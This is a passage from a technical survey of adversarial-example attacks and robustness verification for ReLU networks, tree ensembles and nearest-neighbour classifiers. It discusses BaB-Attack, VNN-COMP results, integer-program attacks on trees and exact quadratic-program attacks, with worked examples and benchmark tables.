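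| 2.0 | 53.6% | 64.4% | 3.2% |
| 2.5 | 24.8% | 53.8% | 0.4% |

At a limit of 2.0, PGD found no adversarial examples for half the images, though nearly all of them had some. But other attacks had done better than PGD and Carlini–Wagner. Earlier researchers had attacked the same network with eleven methods of various kinds and, taking the best result for each image, had cut its accuracy to 35% at a limit of 1.5. The region search lowered accuracy about nine percentage points further than those methods combined, compared with 49 points further than PGD alone.

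On an MNIST network trained to resist L2 changes, PGD with 10,000 restarts was sometimes stronger than the region search. At a limit of 2.5, PGD left 36.6% of images unbroken and the region search left 41.6%. On CIFAR-10, the Carlini–Wagner attack was slightly better on average. On the network with 2.9 million units, PGD with 1,000 restarts and the region search stayed within three points of each other over 100 images. Croce and colleagues think the CIFAR-10 networks are less robust, so even weak attacks find nearly optimal adversarial examples.

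Their case for the region search is that it was never more than five points behind the best attack, while each of the others fell at least 50 points behind in at least one test on MNIST. But it took 150 hours to run on 500 CIFAR-10 images on one graphics processor, compared with 55 for Carlini–Wagner and 18 for PGD at each limit.

### Fixing some units and leaving others free

A region search fixes the state of every unit, which can be as limiting as following the gradient. In the average of a hundred one-ReLU functions, a random point puts each input on one side of 0.3, and a solver confined to that point's region can't move any input across. Searching random regions would fail as often as PGD does. The mixed-integer program succeeded on this function because it didn't fix the states in advance.

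BaB-Attack is a compromise between the two. Zhang, Wang and colleagues designed it for images that standard attacks can't break and verifiers can't certify (*A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks*, 2022). It searches a tree in which each level fixes one more unit as on or off. At the bottom, every unit is fixed, so each path corresponds to a single linear region. Higher up, the search computes a lower bound on the margin for each branch and drops the branch if the bound is positive, as other branch-and-bound methods do.

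Fixing one ReLU as on or off can also determine the state of others, which tightens the bounds further down the tree. In an example from Bunel and colleagues, one ReLU receives x₁ + x₂ and another receives −x₁ − x₂, so whenever the first is on, the second outputs 0.

Verifiers usually split the branch with the worst bound first. This produces a wide, shallow tree, which suits a proof because a proof has to cover every branch. An attacker needs only one adversarial example, so BaB-Attack uses beam search to try to get deep quickly. It splits each branch it has kept into 256 new ones, one for each way of fixing eight more units. The verifier α,β-CROWN then computes straight-line bounds, like those in Wang and colleagues' attack, for all the new branches together on a graphics processor.

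BaB-Attack drops the branches with positive bounds and draws a limited number of the others at random, with probability proportional to

exp(−0.1 × bound)

so a branch with a bound of −10 is about two and a half times as likely to survive as one with −1. Long before it reaches the bottom, it hands the surviving branches to a mixed-integer solver, which has far fewer yes-or-no variables left to settle. The random draw can discard a branch that contains an adversarial example, so a failed run proves nothing. Zhang and colleagues note that the search would become exact if it went back to the discarded branches, but this would usually take too much time and memory.

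### Near-misses from PGD

The rest of the method depends on gradient attacks. Before the search starts, the method runs PGD from many varied starting points and collects a pool of images that the network still labels correctly, but only by a small margin. Running the network on each image shows which units are on and which are off.

Suppose three near-misses put four units in these states:

| Near-miss | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
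|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | on | on | off | on |
| Second | on | off | off | on |
| Third | on | on | off | off |

All three agree on units 1 and 3. In a step called diving, BaB-Attack fixes those two states, on the guess that a real adversarial example will share them, in addition to the ones the beam search has chosen. This leaves only four of the 16 combinations to search.

A second step, local search, starts at the bottom of the tree with one near-miss. It keeps the unit states that all near-misses in the pool share and has the solver choose new states for units 2 and 4, where the near-misses differ. If the result has a smaller margin but still isn't adversarial, the search adds it to the pool and continues from there.

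BaB-Attack therefore uses gradients to find a promising area and a solver to search it more thoroughly. Zhang and colleagues measured how much each part contributed on an MNIST network where the full method broke 32 images. Beam search alone broke 6 of them. Adding diving raised this to 10, and adding local search instead raised it to 31. Most of the successes thus depended on near-misses, which came mainly from gradient search. The verifier's bounds also helped. On a smaller network, beam search broke 16 images when guided by the bounds and 8 when it made random choices.

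### Eighty-eight of 3,200

Zhang and colleagues started with eight networks and all 10,000 test images for each. They ran two versions of PGD, each with 1,000 steps and 500 restarts, and then AutoAttack. They gave the surviving images to the verifier α,β-CROWN. A hard instance is an image that the network labels correctly, that none of these attacks broke, and that the verifier could not certify.

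Two of the eight networks, both CIFAR-10 networks with certified training, had almost no hard instances. Tjeng and colleagues' PGD had missed roughly a fifth of the breakable images on these networks. The longer PGD runs and AutoAttack, which are standard attacks that don't use a network's structure, missed none on the first network and at most one on the second. The first network's adversarial error is therefore 49.85%, within the range of 49.84% to 50.20% that Tjeng and colleagues had established.

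The other six networks left 3,200 hard instances. Zhang and colleagues ran BaB-Attack and a generic mixed-integer solver (Gurobi) on these, with a limit of one hour per image.

| Network and ε | Broken by standard attacks | Hard instances | Broken by BaB-Attack | Broken by generic solver | Breakable images that standard attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, MNIST, 0.3 | 1,576 | 47 | 20 | 20 | 1.3–2.9% |
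| B, MNIST, 0.3 | 2,271 | 616 | 32 | 20 | 1.4–21% |
| C, CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 1,664 | 151 | 3 | 3 | 0.2–8.3% |
| D, CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 1,643 | 265 | 1 | 1 | 0.1–14% |
| E, CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 2,069 | 914 | 6 | 3 | 0.3–31% |
| F, CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 4,207 | 1,207 | 26 | 9 | 0.6–22% |
| All six | 13,430 | 3,200 | 88 | 56 | 0.7–19% |

The network labelled all 13,430 images in the second column correctly before the attack. In the last column, the lower figure is correct if BaB-Attack found every remaining adversarial example, and the higher figure is correct if every hard instance has one.

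BaB-Attack added 88 broken images to those 13,430, an increase of about 0.7%. It lowered accuracy under attack by at most 0.32 percentage points, on network B. Someone who wanted only to measure accuracy under attack could have skipped BaB-Attack.

It did beat the generic solver, by a wider margin in time than in number of successes. Its successes took 36 to 167 seconds on average, depending on the network, while the solver took about a minute on network A and 14 to 37 minutes on the others. Zhang and colleagues also tried six more attacks on the hard instances, including a more compute-intensive version of AutoAttack. Together these broke at most 11, although they ran for seconds per image rather than minutes. More time might have helped them a little, but each version of the original PGD attack had already run for half a million steps per image.

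The experiment was bound to favour BaB-Attack over the standard attacks, because Zhang and colleagues ran it only on images that the standard attacks had failed to break. Its success rate on the 13,430 images that those attacks did break is unknown. Zhang and colleagues recommend using BaB-Attack as a last step, after faster attacks, when someone needs to know a model's robustness precisely.

### The 3,112 that stayed undecided

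BaB-Attack left 3,112 hard instances unresolved. Each either has an adversarial example that no attack found or is safe but not proven safe. On network A, this uncertainty hardly matters, because standard attacks missed at most 2.9% of the breakable images, compared with the 21% that PGD missed in Tjeng and colleagues' tests on a different MNIST network at the same ε. On network E, standard attacks could have missed almost a third of the breakable images.

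The number of hard instances is a poor estimate of the number of hidden adversarial examples, because it also depends on how well the verifier works. Network F had ordinary training, which tends to leave many units able to switch, and α,β-CROWN could certify only 900 of the 6,314 images that the network labelled correctly. The network's adversarial error could be from 79.2% to 91.0%. A better verifier might certify most of its hard instances, even with the same attacks.

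Some evidence suggests that the standard attacks had not reached the lowest margins. On all four networks that Zhang and colleagues plotted, BaB-Attack usually found changes with a smaller margin than PGD or AutoAttack did on the images that no method broke. The lowest possible margin on those images could still be positive.

### How far verifiers reach

Verifiers have improved since 2022, and an annual competition, VNN-COMP, compares them. Each tool gets a network, a set of permitted inputs and a time limit, and has to prove a property or produce a counterexample. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. The verifier α,β-CROWN won for the fourth year in a row in 2024, as Wyllie (2024) reports in *Zhang team reaches new heights in neural network verification*. It has won both competitions since.

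Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe tasks that go well beyond the digit classifiers of 2017. The classifiers for CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and TinyImageNet (200 classes) had 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, and verification tools had 100 seconds per image. The largest network, VGG-16, had 138 million parameters, but some of its tasks allowed changes to only a single pixel. The vision transformers had at most 76,000 parameters, and their designers had reduced them to two or three layers to make verification feasible.

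α,β-CROWN settled 2,575 tasks in the main part of the 2025 competition, with 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples. Scores are relative to the best tool on each benchmark, so even a perfect score doesn't mean that a tool decided every task. The share left undecided would also say little about ordinary images, since the designers of several benchmarks removed the ones that were easy to certify.

The vision transformer benchmark comes closest to Zhang and colleagues' experiment. Its designers kept only images that PGD could not break with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts, and that a simple verifier could not easily certify. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) reports that no tool found a counterexample to any of the benchmark's tasks in the 2023 competition. One team reported proofs for all the tasks, but a problem with an external solver made these proofs unreliable.

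None of the 2025 benchmarks reused Zhang and colleagues' six networks, so we can't tell from the competition how many of the 3,112 images today's tools would settle. Kaulen and colleagues observe that the leading tools have converged on branch and bound with fast bounds computed on graphics processors, which is also the basis of BaB-Attack. SobolBox, which relied on sampling and local optimisation, found 317 counterexamples, fewer than a third of α,β-CROWN's total, though it entered only nine of the 16 main benchmarks.

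### Planted examples and rounding errors

To get hard instances with known answers, Zhou and colleagues trained 26 networks containing a total of 206 hidden adversarial examples. For each chosen image, they picked a random change within ε and trained the network to mislabel the changed image, while using adversarial training to teach it to label the other points within ε correctly. They limited how confidently the network mislabelled the planted example, because confident mistakes were easier for attacks to find. They then discarded any planted example that a stronger attack could still find.

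These networks show that training can hide adversarial examples from PGD, as Tjeng and colleagues warned, but not how often this happens by accident. They also exposed bugs in three leading verifiers, including α,β-CROWN, that caused some of the images to be wrongly certified as safe. A certificate is therefore reliable only if the verifier's code is correct.

Rounding makes some answers uncertain even when the code has no bugs. Verifiers mostly reason about exact numbers, while computers round them, so an input very close to the decision boundary can be adversarial on one machine and harmless on another. Kaulen and colleagues found such cases in 2025 and scored the competition twice, once strictly and once allowing an error of one millionth when checking counterexamples. Under the looser rule, 382 of SobolBox's 1,122 correct "safe" verdicts no longer counted as correct.

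The organisers changed the rule for 2026 so that a counterexample must stay strictly within the permitted inputs (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026). If it violates the property only when an output error of up to 0.0001 is allowed, the tool still gets its points, but the result can't be used to overrule another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases will remain, because the reference computation that checks each counterexample also rounds its numbers.

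## Tree ensembles and nearest-neighbour classifiers

Decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers have no gradient for an attack to follow, whereas neural networks nearly always have one, even if it points the wrong way. An attacker must therefore use the model's structure, attack a smooth substitute, or search without gradients. For some of these models, an exact attack also takes little computation, so the true minimum distortion is easier to find than for large networks.

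### Steps without a slope

A decision tree compares an input's features with thresholds, one at a time, until it reaches a leaf, which holds a number. A tree ensemble adds up the numbers from many trees, and in a two-class problem the sign of the total determines the class. In a random forest, each tree is trained separately on a random sample of the data. In a boosted ensemble, the trees are trained one after another, each to correct the errors of those before it. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) lists malware, phishing and online fraud detection among the uses of these models.

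A tree ensemble's output depends only on which side of each threshold the features fall. A change that crosses no threshold leaves every tree at the same leaf, so the output stays the same. The ensemble therefore divides the input space into boxes, each with a constant output. The gradient is zero inside each box and undefined at the edges, where the output jumps.

PGD steps by the sign of the gradient, which is zero for a tree ensemble, so it never leaves its starting point. Each random restart only changes the starting point, so PGD with a thousand restarts amounts to a thousand random guesses.

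### An integer program for a four-leaf tree

Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2016), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, formulated the search for the nearest adversarial example as a mixed-integer linear program. Their example is a tree with two inputs. The first test is x₀ < 2. If it is true, the next test is x₀ < 1; otherwise, it is x₁ < 1. The attack starts from the input (0, 3), where the tree outputs −2, and succeeds if it raises the output to zero or more.

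| Leaf | Inputs that reach it | Output | Nearest point to (0, 3) | L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x₀ < 1 | −2 | (0, 3) | 0 |
| 2 | 1 ≤ x₀ < 2 | 1 | (1, 3) | 1 |
| 3 | x₀ ≥ 2 and x₁ < 1 | −1 | just below (2, 1) | 2.83 |
| 4 | x₀ ≥ 2 and x₁ ≥ 1 | 2 | (2, 3) | 2 |

Leaves 2 and 4 have the right sign, and leaf 2 is closer, so the minimum distortion is 1. For an ensemble, a table like this would need a row for every combination of leaves that some input can reach. The integer program avoids that by describing each tree separately.

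Each test gets a yes-or-no variable. Here p₀ stands for x₀ < 2, p₁ for x₀ < 1 and p₂ for x₁ < 1, with 1 meaning true. Each leaf gets a variable a₁ to a₄, which is 1 if the input reaches that leaf and 0 otherwise. For the squared L2 distance, the program is

minimise 4 − 3p₀ − p₁ + 4p₂

subject to

p₁ ≤ p₀

a₁ + a₂ = p₀, a₃ + a₄ = 1 − p₀

a₁ ≤ p₁ ≤ 1 − a₂, a₃ ≤ p₂ ≤ 1 − a₄

−2a₁ + a₂ − a₃ + 2a₄ ≥ 0

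At (0, 3), p₀ and p₁ are 1 and p₂ is 0, so the objective is 0. Setting p₁ to 0 raises the objective to 1, because x₀ must then move from 0 to 1. Setting p₀ to 0 as well moves x₀ to 2 and raises the objective to 4. The first constraint rules out an x₀ that is below 1 but not below 2. The next four constraints make the active leaf agree with the tests, and the last requires the new output to have the opposite sign.

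As with the ReLU program, the solver first lets the variables take fractional values. The relaxed optimum has p₀ = 1, p₁ = 1/3, a₁ = 1/3 and a₂ = 2/3, which mixes leaves 1 and 2 so that their outputs cancel. The squared distance is 2/3, so no adversarial example lies closer than about 0.82. The solver then splits on p₁. If p₁ is 1, the constraints force the input into leaf 1, where the output is −2, so that branch contains no adversarial examples. If p₁ is 0, the best solution is leaf 2 at distance 1, which ends the search.

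In an ensemble, each tree has its own leaf variables, trees that use the same test share one variable for it, and the last constraint adds up the outputs of all the trees. The size of the program grows only in proportion to the size of the model. The program also needs no constants like the −1.3 and 0.7 in the ReLU program, where poorly chosen constants weakened the bounds.

An attacker can add further constraints to the program or change what it minimises. If three features record which of three categories an input belongs to, one more equation ensures that exactly one is switched on. Chen and colleagues used the program to minimise an attacker's cost instead of a distance, because some changes are harder to make than others. For example, removing a signature from malware is easier than adding one signed by Microsoft. On a detector of Twitter spam links, their best training method raised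 the minimum cost of evasion to 10.6 times its value under ordinary training.

### Why many small trees are hard to attack exactly

A single tree is easy to attack exactly, because the attacker can check its leaves one by one. Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2020), in *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles*, note that ensembles whose trees each have only one test can also be attacked exactly in polynomial time. In general, however, K trees with N leaves each have up to Nᴷ combinations of leaves, and Kantchelian and colleagues proved that even deciding whether any input makes the sum of the trees' outputs positive is NP-complete.

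Their proof starts from 3-SAT, like Katz and colleagues' proof for ReLU networks. Each variable in the formula becomes a feature, which counts as true if it is above 0.5, and each clause becomes a tree that tests the variables in that clause. For example, the clause "A or not B or C" is false on only one path through its tree, where A is false, B is true and C is false. That path's leaf holds minus the number of clauses in the formula, and every other leaf holds 1.

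With 13 clauses, an assignment that satisfies all of them gives a total of 13. If one clause is false, its tree contributes −13 and the others contribute at most 12, so the total is −1 or lower. A positive total is therefore possible exactly when the formula can be satisfied. The ReLU proof needed extra units to keep the inputs at 0 or 1, but this proof doesn't, because a tree only tests which side of 0.5 an input is on.

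The trees in the proof are at most three tests deep, so even an ensemble of shallow trees can be hard to solve. As with networks, the theorem covers the worst case, and Kantchelian and colleagues found that ordinary ensembles took an acceptable time to solve.

### Twos and sixes

They tried the exact attack on ensembles that tell handwritten 2s from 6s in the MNIST collection. One was a boosted ensemble of 1,000 trees and the other a random forest of 80 deeper trees. For comparison, they trained two linear models, a piecewise-linear model that gives each digit the highest score from 30 linear classifiers, a neural network with three hidden layers, and a kernel machine, which classifies an image by its similarity to selected training examples. The linear models misclassified 1.5% of the test images and all the others at most 0.25%. (Kantchelian and colleagues chose the training settings on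 the test images themselves, so these error rates are a little optimistic.)

They then looked for the nearest adversarial example to each of 100 images that every model classified correctly. The two tree ensembles were the least robust under L0, L1, L2 and L∞, and the kernel machine appeared hardest to fool.

However, they attacked five of the models with an exact solver and the other two, the neural network and the kernel machine, with gradient descent. (Under L0 they searched one pixel at a time instead.) The ranking therefore compares true minimum distortions for the trees with upper bounds for the network and the kernel machine, which may be less robust than they look. Correcting for the average overshoot of about 12% that Carlini and colleagues found wouldn't close a wide gap, but they measured it on other networks with a different attack.

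The comparison with the other three models is sound because the solver found the true distances for all of them. The trees were more fragile than even the plain linear models, which made six times as many mistakes on unaltered images.

### A hardened ensemble that the solver could not finish

Kantchelian and colleagues also wrote a faster attack for use in training. It repeatedly changes the one feature that would move the output furthest toward the wrong class, until the class flips. To find that feature, it goes through each tree once and skips any branch that would require changing more than one feature. This structural search is heuristic and works only for L0, the number of features changed.

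They used the attack to harden a boosted ensemble. In each of 1,000 rounds, the attack changed up to 28 pixels in every training image, and the next tree was trained on these images and the originals. The finished ensemble was trained on more than 11 million adversarial images in total and misclassified 0.20% of the test images, slightly fewer than the original ensemble.

The solver had not finished after a day on a six-core machine. Kantchelian and colleagues then started it from the fast attack's result and kept the best example it found within an hour. By this measure, the hardened ensemble was more robust under L0 than any other model, but clearly less robust than the original ensemble under L1, L2 and L∞.

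Because the searches on the hardened ensemble were unfinished, each of its distances is an upper bound, and its advantage under L0 might shrink or disappear with a longer search. Its losses under the other three distance measures are real, because a longer search could not increase its distances, and the original ensemble's distances were exact.

Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025), in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, used an open-source solver to measure how long the same integer program takes on random forests of different sizes. The time rose with both the depth and the number of the trees, either exponentially or as a large power. A forest with a tenth as many trees was 10 to more than 1,000 times faster to analyse. The researchers also found that robust training methods that were fast and gave good accuracy under attack typically produced models that were slow to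 verify. Chen and colleagues report that a single exact attack can take up to an hour, which is too slow for generating training examples.

### Changing one leaf at a time

Zhang and colleagues designed an attack that uses the structure of the trees without guaranteeing that the adversarial example it finds is the closest one. Every input reaches one leaf in each tree, and they call the list of these leaves a leaf tuple. All inputs with the same tuple lie in one box and get the same output. The point in the box nearest to the original input is easy to compute, since each feature either keeps its value or moves to the closer edge of the box.

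The attack starts from any adversarial example, however distant. At each step, it moves to the tuple closest to the original input among those that differ from the current one in a single leaf and still give a wrong output. It stops when no such move brings it closer. On the four-leaf tree with original input (0, 3), an attack that starts at (5, 2) begins in leaf 4. The nearest point in that leaf to the original input is (2, 3), at distance 2. Switching to leaf 2 gives (1, 3), at distance 1. The only closer leaf gives the right answer, so the attack ends at the true minimum.

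With one tree, every leaf is one switch away. With more trees, the attack can get stuck, as in this pair of trees with a single input:

| Input x | First tree | Second tree | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| 1 to 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 to 3 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 or more | −1 | 2 | 1 |

Suppose the original input is 0 and a positive total means a misclassification. The minimum distortion is 1, but an attack that starts at 5 moves to 3 and stops. It would have to change leaves in both trees at once to reach the nearer adversarial region, and changing only the second tree's leaf gives a correct classification. Zhang and colleagues reduce the risk of getting stuck this way by starting from 20 random adversarial examples and by adding random changes when the attack stops.

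The leaf-tuple attack checks few candidates because only trees with a threshold that currently keeps the adversarial example from moving closer to the original input can lead to an improvement. In one MNIST test, it had about 368 candidates to check per step and stopped after about 159 steps. An alternative that moves one feature at a time needs even less computation but gets stuck more often. On an MNIST ensemble, with the random changes switched off, its adversarial examples were on average an L2 distance of 0.229 from the original inputs, compared with 0.108 for the leaf-tuple attack.

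The next table gives average L∞ distances for two boosted ten-class MNIST ensembles, with pixel values from 0 to 1. The ordinary ensemble has 200 trees per class. The region attack in the last row, from *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2019), uses the model's structure but searches only the boxes that contain nearby training examples.

| Attack | Ordinary ensemble | Multiple of exact distance | Robustly trained ensemble | Multiple of exact distance |
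|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.014 | 1 | 0.270 | 1 |
| Leaf-tuple | 0.029 | 2.07 | 0.290 | 1.07 |
| Cube | 0.056 | 4 | 0.296 | 1.10 |
| HopSkipJump | 0.117 | 8.36 | 0.389 | 1.44 |
| SignOPT | 0.195 | 13.93 | 0.513 | 1.90 |
| Approximate region attack | 0.983 | 70 | 0.690 | 2.56 |

On the ordinary ensemble, the leaf-tuple attack took 0.237 seconds per image and the exact attack took 375. An adversarial change needed only three or four steps on a 255-step grey scale. SignOPT would have suggested that it needed about 50. (The exact distance for this ensemble is an average over 50 images and the others are averages over 500, so the multiples are approximate.)

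Cube, HopSkipJump and SignOPT do not use the trees' structure, but they rely on queries rather than gradients. Cube pushes a few randomly chosen features to the edge of the permitted range and keeps the change if the model's score gets worse. HopSkipJump and SignOPT use only the predicted label and search along the boundary between classes. The table therefore shows what knowledge of the trees adds to a search by queries. It omits PGD because PGD applied directly to these models would not move from its starting point.

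The approximate region attack did worst on both ensembles even though it uses the model's structure, probably because each additional tree cuts the boxes smaller. With hundreds of trees, the box around a training image contains little besides that image, so the attack turns one digit almost entirely into another. Yang and colleagues found that the approximate region attack beat a query attack on only about half of nine smaller datasets when the models were random forests.

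Robust training reduced the differences between attacks, so knowledge of the trees mattered much less. On the robustly trained ensemble, Cube came within 10% of the exact distance and almost matched the leaf-tuple attack. On other ensembles, the leaf-tuple attack often found distances close to the exact ones. On HIGGS, a physics dataset with over ten million training examples, its average L∞ distance matched the exact average to three decimal places. It took 0.036 seconds per example, compared with 52 minutes for the exact solver.

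### Giving trees a gradient

An attacker who wants to follow a gradient anyway can borrow adversarial examples from a neural network, or replace the trees with a smooth imitation. Castiglione, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Scalable Whitebox Attacks on Tree-based Models*, chose the second approach. Instead of sending an input down one branch, each test sends it partly down both, in proportions given by

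S((x − v) / (τσ))

where S is the sigmoid, a smooth curve from 0 to 1, v is the threshold, σ is the feature's standard deviation, and the temperature τ sets how gradual the change is. The output becomes a weighted average of all the leaves, which has a slope everywhere.

On the four-leaf tree with τσ = 1, the smoothed output at (0, 3) is about −0.86, and its slope is 0.82 along x₀ and 0.04 along x₁. The attack correctly increases x₀, but the smoothed output reaches zero at x₀ ≈ 0.92, where the real tree's output is still −2. An attack that stops there has not changed the real tree's prediction. Lowering τσ brings the smoothed tree closer to the real one but flattens the slope at (0, 3). At τσ = 0.1, the slope along x₀ is about 600 times smaller, and at 0.01 it is around 10⁻⁴¹, far too small to move the attack.

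Castiglione and colleagues saw both problems in their experiments and had to tune the temperature for each dataset. They also added random noise to one feature at a time, because the shortest path to a misclassification may start by going against the gradient, as it does in the one-ReLU example.

The attack was competitive with query attacks and much faster. On a boosted ensemble that predicts salary brackets, it lowered accuracy from 85.3% to 0.8% when each feature could move by up to 20 percentile points. GenAttack, a query attack that uses a genetic algorithm, also lowered accuracy to 0.8%, but in timing tests on random forests it took over 100 times as long.

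On a dataset of German loan applicants, GenAttack lowered a boosted ensemble's accuracy from 75% to 25%, while the smoothed gradient attack lowered it only to 42% without noise and 36% with it. These figures vary by seven to nine points between repetitions, but the gap suggests that the gradient attack missed many adversarial examples. Castiglione and colleagues didn't run an exact attack, so GenAttack may also have missed some.

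A gradient attack can also estimate the slope by querying the model. ZOO (zeroth-order optimisation) nudges one feature at a time and records how much the loss changes. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (Rajhans and Khawarev, 2026) compares ZOO with Square Attack, the random search that AutoAttack includes, on tree ensembles that detect phishing links and malicious network traffic. The table gives accuracy under attack, averaged over limits of 0 to 0.3 standard deviations on the change to each feature. Without an attack, every model was at least 96% accurate.

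| Data | XGBoost, ZOO | XGBoost, Square Attack | Random forest, ZOO | Random forest, Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing links | 98.0% | 36.2% | 91.5% | 79.3% |
| Network traffic (UNSW-NB15) | 88.6% | 29.9% | 80.6% | 18.4% |
| Internet-of-things traffic | 97.3% | 46.0% | 67.9% | 48.2% |
| Encrypted traffic | 99.7% | 43.8% | 65.4% | 49.2% |

ZOO barely affected XGBoost, a widely used boosted-tree program, on three of the four datasets. Most of ZOO's small changes to the input don't cross any of the trees' thresholds, so the loss doesn't change and the estimated slope is zero. On the phishing data, increasing the number of steps from 20 to 200 made no difference. Rajhans and Khawarev repeated the experiment with five random seeds, and the gap between the two attacks on XGBoost persisted, averaging between 53 and 58 percentage points depending on the dataset.

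ZOO had the advantage of more queries. With 48 phishing features, it made 980 at each limit, while Square Attack made 150. Wider nudges might have helped ZOO, since they would cross more thresholds.

ZOO did better against random forests. Rajhans and Khawarev attribute this to averaging, which makes a forest's output smoother. But that output is still made of flat steps, and the forest's trees were deeper than XGBoost's in these tests, so ZOO may have done better because its nudges had more thresholds to cross.

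Square Attack doesn't use the trees' structure either, so an attacker could do much better on these models without knowing anything about the trees, just by not relying on an estimated gradient. None of the experiments includes an exact attack, so they don't show how many adversarial examples Square Attack missed. Some of the examples it found may also be impossible in practice, because the attacks change each feature separately and can break the constraints on real network traffic, such as a limit on the number of bytes per packet.

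### One stored neighbour

A nearest-neighbour classifier stores its training points and gives a new input the label of the closest one. Its output is also constant over large regions, with no gradient inside them. But n training points produce only n regions, each containing the inputs closest to one stored point, whereas the number of regions in a tree ensemble or ReLU network can grow exponentially.

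Wang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers*, used this to find the minimum distortion in polynomial time. Let z be the input, xⱼ a stored point from another class and xᵢ a stored point from z's own class. The change δ brings z closer to xⱼ than to xᵢ if

‖z + δ − xⱼ‖² ≤ ‖z + δ − xᵢ‖²

When both sides are multiplied out, the squared term in δ appears on each side and cancels. What remains is linear in δ:

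δ · (xⱼ − xᵢ) + ½(‖z − xᵢ‖² − ‖z − xⱼ‖²) ≥ 0

For each xⱼ, the attacker minimises ‖δ‖² subject to one such inequality for every stored point of z's own class. This is a convex quadratic program, so it can be solved in polynomial time. The smallest answer over all the xⱼ is the minimum distortion. (Under L1 and L∞, the same inequalities lead to linear programs.)

Take the query z = (0, 0), with one stored point of its own class at (1, 0) and two of another class at (−3, 0) and (0, 4). The boundary between an own-class point xᵢ and another point xⱼ lies at a distance of

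(‖z − xⱼ‖² − ‖z − xᵢ‖²) / (2‖xⱼ − xᵢ‖)

from z. For (−3, 0) this is (9 − 1)/(2 × 4) = 1, and for (0, 4) it is (16 − 1)/(2√17) ≈ 1.82. The minimum distortion is therefore 1, and the nearest adversarial example is on the boundary at (−1, 0), which is 2 away from both (1, 0) and (−3, 0).

A second own-class point at (−2, 1.5) shows why a quadratic program is necessary. The point (−1, 0) is now closer to the new point than to (−3, 0), so it is no longer adversarial. The nearest adversarial example moves to (−1, −0.25), where two boundaries meet, and the minimum distortion rises to about 1.03. With thousands of stored points, the boundaries meet at too many corners for an attacker to check each one, but the quadratic program finds the right one.

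The distance formula also saves work, because a region can't be closer to the input than any boundary that separates them. Once the attacker has found an example at distance 1.03, it can skip the region around (0, 4), which is at least 1.82 away. On MNIST there are about 54,000 programs per image, one for each training image of another digit. By starting with the closest training images and skipping regions this way, the attacker had to solve an average of only 2.53 programs per image.

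### Gradient attacks on a smooth substitute

To run a gradient attack on a nearest-neighbour classifier, the attacker replaces the classifier with a smooth substitute in which all stored points influence the prediction and closer ones count for more. Wang and colleagues compared such an attack with their exact attack under L2, on 100 images each.

| Data | Exact | Gradient attack on substitute | Straight line toward a training image |
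|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.491 | 1.616 | 1.851 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1.128 | 1.264 | 1.446 |

The gradient attack found distances 8% longer than the exact ones on MNIST and 12% longer on Fashion-MNIST, about the same gap as Carlini and colleagues measured on small networks. Here, though, the exact attack took only slightly longer on MNIST, at 178 seconds for all 100 images compared with 164 for the gradient attack, and it was faster on Fashion-MNIST. When the attacker solved programs only for the ten closest training images, the average distances matched the exact ones to three decimal places.

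Fast exact search also gives the nearest-neighbour classifier's true adversarial error, which was 27.06% on MNIST under L∞ with ε = 0.1. A neural network with ordinary training made fewer mistakes on unaltered digits (1.07% against 3.41%), but an attack raised its error to 81.68%, and the verifier that Wang and colleagues tried could not certify any image. They don't recommend nearest neighbours for harder tasks, where accuracy on unaltered inputs is too low.

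Yang and colleagues found much larger gaps. They compared their exact region-based attack, which also solves one convex program per region, with PGD on a smooth substitute, using L∞ distance and nine small datasets.

| Data | Exact region attack | PGD on substitute | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian credit | 0.151 | 0.379 | 2.5 |
| Breast cancer | 0.137 | 0.358 | 2.6 |
| Forest cover | 0.066 | 0.246 | 3.7 |
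| Diabetes | 0.035 | 0.165 | 4.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST, classes 0 and 6 | 0.029 | 0.187 | 6.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, classes 3 and 5 | 0.075 | 0.259 | 3.5 |
| Fourclass | 0.090 | 0.137 | 1.5 |
| Halfmoon | 0.058 | 0.102 | 1.8 |
| MNIST, digits 1 and 7 | 0.070 | 0.262 | 3.7 |

The gap is probably partly due to a poor gradient attack. On eight of the nine datasets, moving the input toward the centre of nearby points from the other class worked better than PGD. PGD also looks for any adversarial example within a distance limit, while this test scores attacks on how close their examples are to the original input. Sitawarin and Wagner (2020), in *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models*, say that gradient attacks are generally bad at minimising L∞ distance, so they use L2.

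*Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers* (2022) extends the exact computation of minimum distortions to models that compare an input with prototypes instead of stored training points. The distances it covers include LPIPS, which is meant to match human perception.

### Several neighbours and the return of the gradient

Many nearest-neighbour classifiers take a vote among the k closest points. The exact attack soon becomes impractical for these classifiers as k grows, because each set of k stored points can have its own region, and with n stored points the number of regions grows roughly as nᵏ. An attacker can search only a few of them, so the result is again only an upper bound on the minimum distortion. On a task with 0s and 8s from MNIST, Wang and colleagues' lower and upper bounds on the average minimum distortion were 2.27 and 2.49 for one neighbour, and 2.18 and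 3.79 for nine.

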